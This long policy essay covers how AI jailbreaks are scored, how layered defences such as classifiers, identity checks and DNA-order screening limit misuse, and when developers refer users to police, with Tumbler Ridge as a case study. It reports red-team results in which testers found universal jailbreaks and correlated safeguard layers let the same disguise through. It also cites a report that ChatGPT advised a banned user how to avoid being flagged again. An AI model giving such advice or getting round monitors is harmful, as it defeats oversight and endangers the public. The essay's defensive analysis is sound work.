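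### Scoring a secret jailbreak with one catastrophic answer

The scale works less well for the jailbreaks that most trouble critics of rapid response. Suppose an attacker spends months finding a technique that unblocks a single answer, which supplies the last missing piece of a devastating attack. The technique would score 4, the maximum, for capability gain. It would score 0 for breadth if it worked on only one vulnerability, and 0 for discoverability because the draft assigns that score to techniques that take months of specialist work. Two of the four axes would add nothing to the total, although neither low score means the attacker is less dangerous.

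A low score for discoverability is sensible when a trusted researcher has found the jailbreak and told only the developer. If an attacker already has it, the low score is misleading, because the difficulty of finding the jailbreak limits how many other people will use it but does not stop the attacker.

To correct such cases, Anthropic's draft treats the total as setting a minimum level, which assessors may raise but never lower. The reasons it lists for raising the level include an output severe enough to require a response by itself, even if the technique is "narrow or unreliable". Assessors may also raise it if no fix is available in the near term, or if the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with another.

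This lets assessors rate the secret jailbreak correctly but does not require them to. They would have to recognise that the answer was catastrophic, then choose a level that might mean withdrawing a profitable product. Anthropic and the government could not agree on that kind of judgement in June. A firmer rule would set a high minimum level for any jailbreak that produces an output from an agreed list of the most dangerous kinds.

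A later version of the scale may depend less on discretion. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, with four axes very similar to the earlier ones, each scored from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that capability gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. That should raise the rating of an easily used, secret jailbreak that gives full help with one task, and limit the rating of a public, universal and equally easy one that offers only slightly more than existing tools. If assessors simply added the scores, the first could get 3 + 0 + 3 + 0 = 6, while the second would get 1 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 10. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

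The Forum's framework covers only cyber jailbreaks, as Kumari also notes in *Explained*. As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable scale for biology. Anthropic revised Fable 5's biology safeguards in August, but the aim was to reduce false alarms. Its tests suggested that Fable 5 would pass biology questions to a weaker model about 85% less often.

Adapting the cyber scale to biology would be difficult. Anthropic could compare models on the Amazon examples by checking whether each found the same flaw. In biology, two models may give similar advice about a laboratory procedure, but the wording does not show whether either model's advice works or how much it would help. Breadth is also harder to score, because a narrow jailbreak of little use to a novice may be all an expert needs.

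The proposals also do not specify how fast a developer must act at each level. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately after confirming the severity, but it sets no deadline for stopping the jailbreak from working. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Anthropic's example of this class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. By contrast, someone who has saved one answer about a biological weapon may cause no visible damage for months, so assessors would have to rate the jailbreak from the answer alone.

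## Defences that do not wait for a jailbreak to be noticed

A developer can't patch a jailbreak it doesn't know about. Developers say they never meant to rely on rapid response alone, and that their other defences apply to every request and account, including an attacker's first.

Three such defences each lower a different factor in the formula for low-volume harm, N × Pr(W > T) × Δp × D. A classifier that blocks answers during the conversation lowers Pr(W > T) by lengthening T, the required access time, because the attacker needs more attempts for each answer. Restricting the most dangerous capabilities to verified people lowers N, the number of attackers who can use a jailbreak. A barrier outside the model, such as a check on DNA orders, lowers Δp, the added chance of success, because good answers are less useful to an attacker who cannot get the materials.

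### Anthropic's argument of May 2025

Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report gives an early public version of the layered argument. The company's policy required protection that was robust to persistent attempts at misuse. Anthropic interpreted this as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely paths to a weapon, and rejected the interpretation that the safeguards had to be 100% effective.

The report considers seven ways to get sustained help from a model. An attacker might use a public jailbreak, find a private one, buy one, exploit an account that is exempt from the classifiers, steal the model's parameters, use a stolen copy that someone else has released, or ask only innocent-looking questions. Anthropic thought a public jailbreak was by far the most likely. It intended its classifiers to make such jailbreaks rare and its rapid response to make them short-lived.

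Rapid response does less against the other routes. It has no effect on a stolen copy of the model, and it works on a private jailbreak only after someone else has found or reported it. Anthropic considered a purchased jailbreak unlikely to give lasting help, because someone would have to find it well before the bounty hunters did and sell it only to people who kept quiet, and the attacker would have to be among the buyers. That reasoning is convincing for a project that needs months of access, but an attacker who needs only one afternoon can manage with a much shorter head start on the bounty hunters.

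The policy also called for Anthropic to show that it would fix jailbreaks quickly enough to keep them from meaningfully increasing anyone's ability to cause a catastrophe. The speed needed depends on the required access time, which the report assumes is weeks or months.

### Blocking answers during the conversation

A classifier can slow an attacker down even after a jailbreak has got past it. In the 2025 public challenge, four people got answers to all eight forbidden questions, and each needed at least 33 hours. Even after getting seven answers, each of them took at least three more hours to get the eighth.

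If every new question took three hours, thirty questions would take 90 hours, or just over eleven working days. In the worked example with an average window of eight days, an attack that needs two days has an 87% chance of finishing before the patch, compared with 23% for one that needs just over eleven. Classifiers can therefore slow down an attack that would otherwise be too fast for rapid response, so that a patch can interrupt it. Three hours was the minimum in the challenge, so the real delay could be longer, but the challenge classifiers were larger and stricter than the ones Anthropic planned to deploy.

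Answers obtained through a jailbreak may also be worse. Anthropic gave 24 people with a scientific or technical background but no experience in biology up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire a virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The jailbreak group's plans scored about the same as the internet group's, while the unguarded group did significantly better. With groups this small, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. Anthropic warns against assuming that all jailbreaks degrade a model this much.

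At least one defence, blocking, does not depend on someone noticing the jailbreak first. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a universal jailbreak that the company found by automated search. In this case, all of the protection came from blocking. With blocking off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of cyber tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With blocking on, the jailbroken model solved 10%, and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

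An attacker may still get some help before the block. When Anthropic had its model attempt to exploit flaws in a browser component, with a budget of 300 turns per run, Fable 5's cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. Many of those turns may have been harmless preparation. A classifier that takes that long to react would stop a long intrusion but might miss a task that takes ten turns. The runs involved no jailbreak, and a jailbreak could have delayed the flag further.

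### What testers found in 2026

Test results from 2026 seem to conflict. CNAS reports that in January, nobody found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's defences in more than 1,700 hours of attack. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes that defence, a successor to the 2025 classifiers. In April, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours. The table adds AISI's results for two later models.

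| Safeguards tested | Testers | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's newer classifiers, January | Red-teamers | Over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak, but some narrower ones |
| GPT-5.5, cyber | AISI | Six hours | A universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied |
| Fable 5, cyber | AISI | A few hours | Answers to single questions |
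| Fable 5, cyber | AISI | About two more days | Some steps of longer agent tasks, but no reliable completion |
| GPT-5.6, cyber | AISI | Often within hours | Universal jailbreaks in every round of testing |

OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after the test, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks AISI reported in GPT-5.6. AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

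The January result is compatible with the others. Its 1,700 hours are a total across testers. If a universal jailbreak takes one skilled person 50 hours of continuous work, 170 people who each try for ten hours may never find one. Its 198,000 attempts are also fewer than a third of the 660,000 queries in the automated search that broke an Anthropic classifier in February. AISI's results in the table all concern cyber requests, which a developer may guard against less closely than biology requests.

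In June, Anthropic said it expected Fable 5's cyber safeguards to hold for several days against continuous attack by top experts. Even if that estimate is right, rapid response is still needed once the experts get through. By September, Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for the successor model, Fable 5.1.

### Why an expert's hours are not a novice's

None of these times measures how long a novice would need. AISI's testers are professionals, and OpenAI gave them help that no attacker would get. While attacking GPT-5.6, they could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. A novice without that access might work for months and find nothing.

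But a novice can buy or copy a jailbreak instead of finding one, so the hours a red team reports spending are better evidence of how quickly a strong team could find a jailbreak than of how much work later users have to do.

The number of hours it takes to break a model is unreliable even for comparing models. Davies (2025), a member of AISI's red team, calls it a "pretty rough metric" in his talk *State of Jailbreaks*. His team broke one model in ten minutes because it already knew a public attack that worked, while a model released six months later took more than seven hours. The time also depends on the subject of the request. For a single model, biological misuse took about five hours and other harmful requests about ten minutes. By then the team had broken every model it had tested. AISI similarly warned that the times in its Fable 5 results, which came from a short testing period and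 an unfamiliar kind of task, do not measure the model's relative robustness.

A fairer comparison uses the same attacker on each model. Anthropic's automated red-teamer got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7. This suggests a real improvement against that attacker, although Anthropic designed both the attacker and the defence.

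### Restricting access by identity

A developer can also restrict the most dangerous capabilities to users it has vetted. In April 2026 Anthropic released its first Mythos-class model only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. It has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to its models with looser biology safeguards. OpenAI runs one programme for vetted life-science organisations and another, Trusted Access for Cyber, for organisations and individuals. OpenAI gives verified users help that it withholds from the public, but it still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous requests.

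These programmes depend on the classifiers because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same parameters, so a member of the public who gets past Fable 5's filters reaches the capabilities that Anthropic reserves for its partners. Redwood Research proposed a stronger separation. The developer would remove biology, particularly virology and synthetic biology, from the main model's training data and teach it only to a second model, which users could access after submitting a passport. Jailbreaking the public model would then help an attacker little, because that model would not have been trained on the relevant material, though it would also be poor at ordinary biology.

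Identity checks make bans more effective because they make it harder for a banned user to open a new account. In the earlier example of a patched jailbreak, each attempt has a 1.3% chance of succeeding, and each failure has a 5% chance of getting the account banned. The table gives the attacker's chance of collecting enough answers before running out of accounts.

| Answers needed | One verified account | Ten stolen accounts |
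|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 90% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 47% |
| 10 | Almost never | 0.2% |

An attacker who can't replace a banned account is unlikely to get even three answers, but ten stolen accounts bring the chance of doing so back to nearly 50%. If the jailbreak works almost every time, the attacker rarely triggers a ban and may need only one account.

OpenAI requires individual members of its cyber programme to turn on extra account security to keep using its most capable cyber models. Anthropic pays outside firms to look for leaked access keys, especially those of organisations exempt from its classifiers, and sets security requirements for these organisations. In 2025 it judged that an attacker was unlikely to succeed by this route, but contractors' workers did use a key to reach Mythos Preview without biology filters.

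Account security does not help when an account's owner lets an attacker use it or asks questions on the attacker's behalf. The developer then has to notice a change in the questions sent from the account, which is hard if the owner is a virologist, because the account was exempted so that its owner could ask about viruses. A verified specialist's account may therefore be more useful to an attacker than dozens of ordinary ones.

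### Barriers outside the model

An attacker who gets answers from a jailbroken model still has to carry out the attack. Many biology projects use DNA that a company makes to order. Before filling an order, the company can compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Because these checks happen after the model has answered, they can stop someone who asked it only three questions, even if the developer never noticed the jailbreak.

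The value of screening depends on how much of the market it covers. Suppose companies that screen make up 80% of the market and refuse 90% of dangerous orders. A buyer who chose a company at random would succeed 28% of the time, but one who knew which companies did not screen could avoid the check. This loophole is the main argument for making screening compulsory.

Screening began as a voluntary practice in the United States. A 2024 federal framework required recipients of federal research funding to buy from companies that screen, but it did not cover other buyers. A May 2025 executive order directed officials to revise or replace that framework, so its terms may not reflect the current rules. Screening also does not protect against chemical weapons or any other attack that doesn't require ordered DNA.

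Ordinary computer security plays a similar role against cyberattacks. In AISI's tests for Anthropic, Mythos 5 completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI then tested models on a similar network with antivirus software on every machine and a few other basic protections. As of June 2026, no model had completed that attack, though the margin was small because one had reached step 21 of 23. Neither network had staff who responded to the intrusion. The result still suggests that network owners can stop some attacks that the model's developer has failed to prevent.

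### When one jailbreak defeats several layers

Layers of defence multiply an attacker's work only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose refusal training lets through 40% of disguised requests, an input classifier 20% and an output classifier 10%. If the failures are independent, 0.8% of requests get past all three. An attacker who wants ten answers would need 1,250 attempts on average. If each failed attempt carries a 5% risk of a ban, the attacker would also lose about 62 accounts.

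Now suppose one disguise gets requests past all three layers because the developer trained them on similar examples. The attacker gets ten answers from ten requests and loses no accounts. Tests of each layer against other attacks would still give the same reassuring figures.

A check on DNA orders would help in both cases, because a disguised prompt does not change what the attacker has to buy. If the check stops four in five dangerous orders, an attacker with all ten answers still has a one in five chance of getting the DNA with a single order. The check would be less independent of the model's safeguards if the model also advised on evading it, so developers have good reason to forbid such advice.

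Tests of GPT-5.5 produced both outcomes. In OpenAI's biology tests, experts could get the model to give forbidden help, but a separate classifier recognised the most serious jailbreaks. In AISI's cyber test, a single technique got harmful content past all the safeguards.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 suggest that its layers often miss the same cases. On a deliberately difficult set of biology cases, its monitoring caught 87.7% when checking the request and 89.7% when checking the answer. If the misses were independent and either check were enough to catch a case, about 1.3% would escape both. The overall catch rate was 94.8%, so 5.2% escaped, about four times as many. For cyber cases, about 5% would escape if the misses were independent, but 19.4% did. OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to reduce such shared mistakes.

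A second classifier does not always provide a second chance to catch an attacker. Both companies use a first stage that needs little compute to choose which exchanges a more careful second stage will examine. This saves compute and reduces false alarms, but the second stage never examines harmful exchanges that the first one misses. If each stage catches 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives, and both must flag an exchange before the system blocks it, the pair catches only about 90%.

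### What the extra layers cost

These defences also affect people who have never tried a jailbreak. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including everyday ones about symptoms and laboratory results. The company says waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In August it rewrote the list of permitted and forbidden content and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85%.

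The revision helped patients, students and doctors much more than researchers. Fable 5 still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic accepts that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology and drug development. Such work is hard to separate from weapons research by subject alone. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against.

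Security professionals have a similar problem. SecurityBrief UK reports that Fable 5's safeguards at launch blocked penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its own systems. OpenAI says its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those for earlier models. The company lets users retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

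Verification can restore some of this access, but it reduces privacy. Redwood Research's proposal would link a passport to every question someone asks about dangerous biology. Redwood says developers should tell people not to expect such questions to be private, and compares them to emails sent to a contractor. Anyone who stole these records would learn who works on dangerous organisms and what they are trying to do.

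Some legitimate researchers will not qualify however much they disclose. OpenAI's biology programme accepts only organisations, so a scientist working alone cannot join. The company is also restricting its cyber programme in countries it considers high-risk. Researchers in those countries may need to study a local outbreak or defend a hospital's network as much as researchers who qualify.

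## Attribution, police referral and deterrence after misuse is found

A check on DNA orders can stop an attacker nobody has noticed, but police can act only once they know whom to look for. The argument that patching comes too late depends on its fourth premise, that nothing later, including police action, stops the attack. That premise is often false for slow attacks.

When misuse is found late, police may still intercept the attacker before the attack, courts may punish the attacker afterwards, and the prospect of being caught may deter other people. Of these, only interception protects the attack's intended victims.

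### Catching the attacker before the attack

Let A be the time from the attacker's first question to the attack itself, and I the time police need to identify and reach the attacker after the developer notices the misuse. L is again the detection lag. Interception is possible only if

L + I < A

Neither the patch time nor the required access time matters for police referral. If someone collects every answer in two days, before the patch is in place, and then spends four months in a laboratory, the police have those four months to act.

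The timeline below uses invented figures. In both cases the developer notices the jailbreak after seven days, and police take another 30 days to reach the attacker.

| Day | Months-long weapons attempt | One-day intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The attacker asks the first questions | An agent starts breaking into a network |
| 1 | The attacker is still collecting answers | The agent has copied the data |
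| 2 | The attacker has every answer and starts practical work | The thieves are using or selling the data |
| 7 | The developer notices the jailbreak | The developer notices the jailbreak |
| 8 | The patch starts working | The patch starts working |
| 37 | Police reach the attacker | Police reach the thieves |
| 120 | The attack would have taken place | |

Police have 83 days to spare in the weapons case but are 36 days too late in the intrusion case. Faster police work would not have prevented the theft, because the developer noticed nothing until six days afterwards. A prompt warning would help the victim more, since they could change stolen passwords and check whether the intruder is still inside.

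The weapons case looks much worse if the jailbreak is private. To leave police their 30 days, the developer has to notice within 90 days. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, this is almost certain if the mean lag is seven days, but the chance is 39% if the mean is six months. With a lag that long, a 30-day retention rule will probably have deleted the attacker's questions before anyone looks for them.

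US law lets police act before an attack, because trying to make or acquire a biological agent for use as a weapon is itself a federal crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. But they need evidence of intent, which a list of questions about a virus may not provide.

An investigation can also prompt an attacker to act sooner. Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo underground on 20 March 1995, two days before a police raid that its leaders knew was coming. Warnings and bans from an AI company carry the same risk. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the hypothetical developer suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans the account. It reports the most serious cases to the authorities after human review. A suspect could therefore be alerted several times before the police hear of the case. For a suspected weapons project, it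 would be safer to call the police first and let them advise on when to close the account.

### From an account to a person

Attribution means working out who was behind the misuse. A developer starts with an account, and needs several kinds of record to get from there to a person whom police can find:

- stored conversations, which show what the user asked for and may reveal a place, a workplace or an intention
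- sign-up and payment details, such as a phone number, a bank card or a passport
- network and device records, which show where the user connected from and on what machine
- links between accounts, such as a shared card or device, or the same unusual question.

Each kind of record used to trace misuse can fail. A stolen account leads police to its innocent owner, and a payment made through someone else leads them to that person. Services that hide a user's network address also hide the user's location. If the conversations have been deleted, police have a name but no evidence of what the person wanted. Even a complete set of records identifies only the person who typed the questions, who may have been asking for someone else.

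Identity checks help most here. Redwood Research proposed its passport check partly so that the authorities could prosecute a would-be bioterrorist. It would also consider suing banned users for breach of contract and temporarily banning people closely associated with them. Both measures depend on knowing a person's real name and can be used without proof of a crime.

Some governments want companies to keep more of these records. The Korea Times' *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access* (2026) describes a Canadian bill that would make electronic service providers retain more metadata about their customers and make it easier for police to obtain. Metadata, which includes when and from where someone sent a communication, could help connect five accounts to one person but would not show what any of them asked. The House of Commons has approved the bill, and the Senate proposed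 amendments in late November 2026. More than 20 civil society groups oppose it, and technology companies have warned that they might withdraw some services from Canada.

### The anthrax letters

Attribution can take years even when the attacker leaves physical evidence. In autumn 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. The known letters are postmarked 18 September and 9 October. Five people died and 17 others fell ill.

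Investigators of the 2001 anthrax letters had the envelopes, the handwriting and the powder. Doctors confirmed the first case on 4 October, five days before the second batch of letters was postmarked, but nobody could have traced the sender in that time. According to the US Department of Justice, the investigation eventually included more than 10,000 interviews and 80 searches.

For years the FBI concentrated on the wrong man. In August 2002 the attorney general publicly called Steven Hatfill, a former army scientist, a "person of interest". Hatfill sued, and in 2008 the government agreed to a settlement worth about $5.8 million. By then geneticists had found distinctive mutations in the spores from the letters and matched them to a flask at an army laboratory in Maryland. Bruce Ivins, the microbiologist who looked after the flask, killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge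 him. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, almost eight and a half years after the first letters, and named Ivins as the sole attacker. No court tested that conclusion, and in 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the spores had come from.

A developer's logs could make such a case much faster, because they may identify the attacker's account, while a powder can be traced only to a laboratory. But detectives would first have to suspect that the attacker had used an AI model, and then ask the right company while it still had the records. Investigators in the anthrax case took about seven years to reach a suspect whom prosecutors were ready to charge, and few AI companies keep ordinary conversations for that long.

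### Tumbler Ridge

The best-documented case of a developer finding a dangerous user before an attack is the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, which did not involve jailbreaks for weapons. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. Another 27 people were injured, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*.

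OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers, who considered both a ban and a report to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which it required for a police referral.

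The decision was apparently contested. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* cites a Wall Street Journal report that employees discussed alerting Canadian police before the company decided against it. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs suing OpenAI say two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the authorities. No court has yet ruled on that claim.

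After the ban, she opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for recognising returning banned users missed. The company found it only after the police had released her name, which made the two accounts easy to link. Global News cites a report in the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT advised her, on the second account, how to avoid being flagged again.

OpenAI's lawyers say that use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. If so, a monitor that looked for rising activity would have rated her a lower risk as the attack approached.

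L was short enough for interception, and A was about eight months from the ban. Police would have had ample time to act, but OpenAI did not alert them before the attack. A report might still have failed to prevent it. Diab points out in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, an essay summarised by the trade site PYMNTS, that police and mental-health professionals already knew a good deal about her and had concerns about firearms. Police might have treated OpenAI's report as one more worrying sign about someone they had already assessed, or it might have persuaded them to act.

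Some months before O'Leary's letter of 26 February, OpenAI brought in mental-health and behavioural experts to help with difficult cases and loosened its referral criteria, so that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will consider a referral. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have reported the June account under the new rules. After the shooting, the company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police, according to DW.

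### What a company may report and what it must

The main US law on disclosing users' messages is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It generally forbids companies that store or transmit communications for the public from disclosing their contents, but it has exceptions. In an emergency, a provider may give contents to a government agency if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. A parallel exception covers account records, and disclosure is optional under both.

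The exception has two limits that matter in weapons cases. The Act defines a governmental entity as a US federal, state or local body, so its wording does not plainly cover a report sent straight to Canadian police, though a company could send the report through the FBI. The exception also depends on urgency. Someone at the start of a four-month project may be very dangerous without creating an emergency that requires disclosure that day, even though a report at that stage would give police the most time to act.

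It is unclear whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots. Congress wrote it for email and data storage, where a provider holds messages between people, but ChatGPT is itself one side of the conversation. OpenAI cited the Act when it asked a federal court in California to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations sealed. On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that the company had "not shown the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT". Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she allowed OpenAI to black out practical instructions for making explosives or other weapons, but ordered most of the rest to be made public. Her ruling concerned court documents and does not settle the question for other cases. If other courts agree with her, AI companies will find it harder to cite the Act as a reason not to call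 the police.

The companies' policies also emphasise urgency. OpenAI's test is an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and the looser criteria change what counts as evidence of that risk but keep the word "imminent". Google's policy on government requests allows Google to give information to an agency if it reasonably believes this can prevent a death or serious physical harm. Anthropic's privacy policy similarly allows disclosure to protect people's safety. Both are general permissions that cover all kinds of user data, and neither specifies what in a chatbot conversation would lead to a report. In the GTG-1002 espionage case, Anthropic said it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

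The law requires companies to report only some kinds of misuse. US companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material that they find, but no general federal law makes them report a user who seems to be planning violence. A California law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These include harm from a catastrophic risk that has already materialised, but probably not cases where a user has obtained dangerous answers and not yet used them. The European Union's Digital Services Act more broadly requires hosting services to tell the authorities promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, though lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot is a hosting service.

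The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits are trying to establish a duty through the courts. British Columbia sued in September 2026, and by late November there were 41 suits. Sharma (2026), a consultant, explains in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that the province relies on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case in which California's supreme court held that psychotherapists may have to protect people whom their patients threaten. No court has applied that duty to an AI company. In November, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist and that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot.

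The province's claim depends on what OpenAI's reviewers knew. If courts accept it, a company that reviews worrying accounts could be liable for failing to report one, while a company that never reviews them would face less liability. This would give companies a reason not to look, which would lengthen the detection lag. Any duty to report would therefore need to come with a duty to monitor, at least for the most serious subjects.

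Canada's Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would require chatbot services to interrupt a conversation and direct the user to human help if the user expresses an intention to hurt others. Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* says that a new regulator would also issue guidelines on when services should notify the national police, the RCMP, about signs that someone will commit an act causing death or serious harm. The summary mentions no requirement that the act be imminent, which could make the guidelines more useful against slow projects than OpenAI's test. But it says the bill would not require services to monitor proactively for all harmful content. Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the maximum fine at 5% of global revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater. The bill was still before a Commons committee on 19 November,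 according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026).

### Where to set the threshold

The case for reporting more users is that police can do things a company can't. A company can close an account, but police can visit the person, speak to relatives, check for weapons and compare the report with what they already know. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said after meeting OpenAI that "internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake". A company also has reasons not to report users, since every report risks bad publicity and the loss of a customer's trust.

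Opponents reply that most reports would be about harmless people. Diab notes that AI systems process a huge amount of fictional, emotional and hypothetical talk about violence, and that a company seldom knows enough about a user's history to tell which of it is serious. CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown, who recalls that automatic reporting of child pornography caught parents who had photographed their own child in the bath. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a law firm's campaign page, quotes OpenAI as warning that police who turn up unannounced could cause a young person "distress".

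An invented example shows the tradeoff between the two positions. Each month, reviewers at an AI company read 1,000 worrying accounts, five of which belong to people who will attempt serious violence. Under a strict threshold, the company reports 20 accounts to the police, including one of the five. Under a looser one, it reports 300, including four. The 280 extra reports include three more attackers, or one for every 93 reports. If a police visit prevents only one attack in ten, the extra reports prevent one attack about every three months, and police investigate more than 900 harmless people for each attack prevented.

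Whether the unnecessary visits are worthwhile depends on the size of the attack they might prevent. A community might accept 900 of them to prevent a school shooting, and would surely accept them to prevent a pandemic. There could also be fewer reports about weapons of mass destruction, because far fewer people ask for detailed help with a pathogen than write violent stories. The harmless people among them would include virologists and students, and a specialist reviewer is more likely to recognise them than a patrol officer is. A lower referral threshold is therefore easier to justify for biological weapons than for violence in general. A single threshold for every subject would probably be too high for biological weapons or too low for general violence.

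Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, objects that lower referral thresholds would harm privacy. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) argues that the same standard would logically extend to email, text messages and stored documents, since technology companies handle nearly everything people write. Geist wants companies to publish how they decide on referrals and to be judged on whether they follow their own process. That would help outsiders assess a policy, but the process failed in June 2025 even though OpenAI appears to have followed it.

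People may also stop confiding in chatbots if they expect a visit from the police. Some of them would be in distress and might otherwise have accepted a suggestion to get help. The users developers most want to catch might move to an open-weight model with no reporting. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, republished by a Canadian civil-liberties group, adds that vague duties combined with large fines give companies a strong incentive to over-report. The guidelines planned under C-34 could reduce that pressure if they clearly specify when a company need not call the police.

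Diab prefers voluntary cooperation between companies, police and mental-health experts to a legal duty to report, but he told CityNews in September that C-34 and existing criminal law would together give police and prosecutors adequate tools. He also considers a middle course, in which an independent body reviews cases before police see them. This would filter out some false reports but, as he says, would still depend on large-scale monitoring of private conversations. The review would also add time to I, which could still leave time to stop a four-month project but not a shooting planned for the weekend.

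### Who is deterred

In the simplest model of deterrence, a would-be offender weighs the expected gain against the expected penalty, which is the chance of being caught multiplied by the punishment. In that model, a 1% chance of ten years in prison deters as well as a 10% chance of one year, since both average about five weeks.

In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime much more consistently than the severity of the sentence. He found little evidence that lengthening already long sentences deters many crimes. A 2017 review by the economists Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary similarly found that more police reduce crime, but found weaker evidence that harsher sentences do. Most of this research concerns ordinary crimes such as burglary and assault, which happen often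 enough for researchers to measure changes in their rates, and nobody has comparable data on biological attacks.

In Nagin's account, deterrence depends on the risk that offenders perceive. Secret monitoring can lead to an arrest but cannot deter anyone, so a developer that wants to deter misuse has to publicise some of its bans and referrals. But hobbyists and independent researchers may take the most notice, and a developer that threatens them with the police may receive fewer reports and learn of jailbreaks later.

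Fraudsters who want money come closest to the simple model of deterrence. Suppose a developer detects 90% of fraud rings and identifies the members of 30% of those, and foreign police arrest 5% of the people identified. The chance of arrest is then 1.35%. Perfect detection would raise it only to 1.5%, while doubling the arrest rate would raise it to 2.7%. The developer can do more by reducing the ring's income. Bans and quick patches make each scam less profitable, and a ring that expects to lose its accounts every few days may decide the AI model isn't worth the trouble.

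A lone attacker who is prepared to die has no reason to fear prison. Van Rootselaar, for example, killed herself at the scene. But such a person may still fear failure. If would-be attackers think police will probably reach them while they are still preparing, some may give up, or at least avoid the hosted models that would help them most. Arrests that stop individual attacks may therefore also deter others by making them expect to fail. This effect is likely to be weak in people who are acutely ill or in despair, because they may not be weighing their chances.

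State-backed groups can usually ignore foreign police because their own government protects them. Anthropic could close the accounts behind the GTG-1002 campaign, but it could not arrest anyone. Any penalty has to come from other governments, through sanctions, criminal charges that keep the hackers from travelling, or retaliation. Those governments need evidence strong enough to accuse another country in public, and an ally may not accept a private company's logs if it cannot inspect them. Spies also accept exposure as a normal risk of their work. A state considering a biological attack would have much more to fear from being identified, since the victim might respond with war. It would also have its own scientists, so it might not need to ask a commercial chatbot anything that could be traced.
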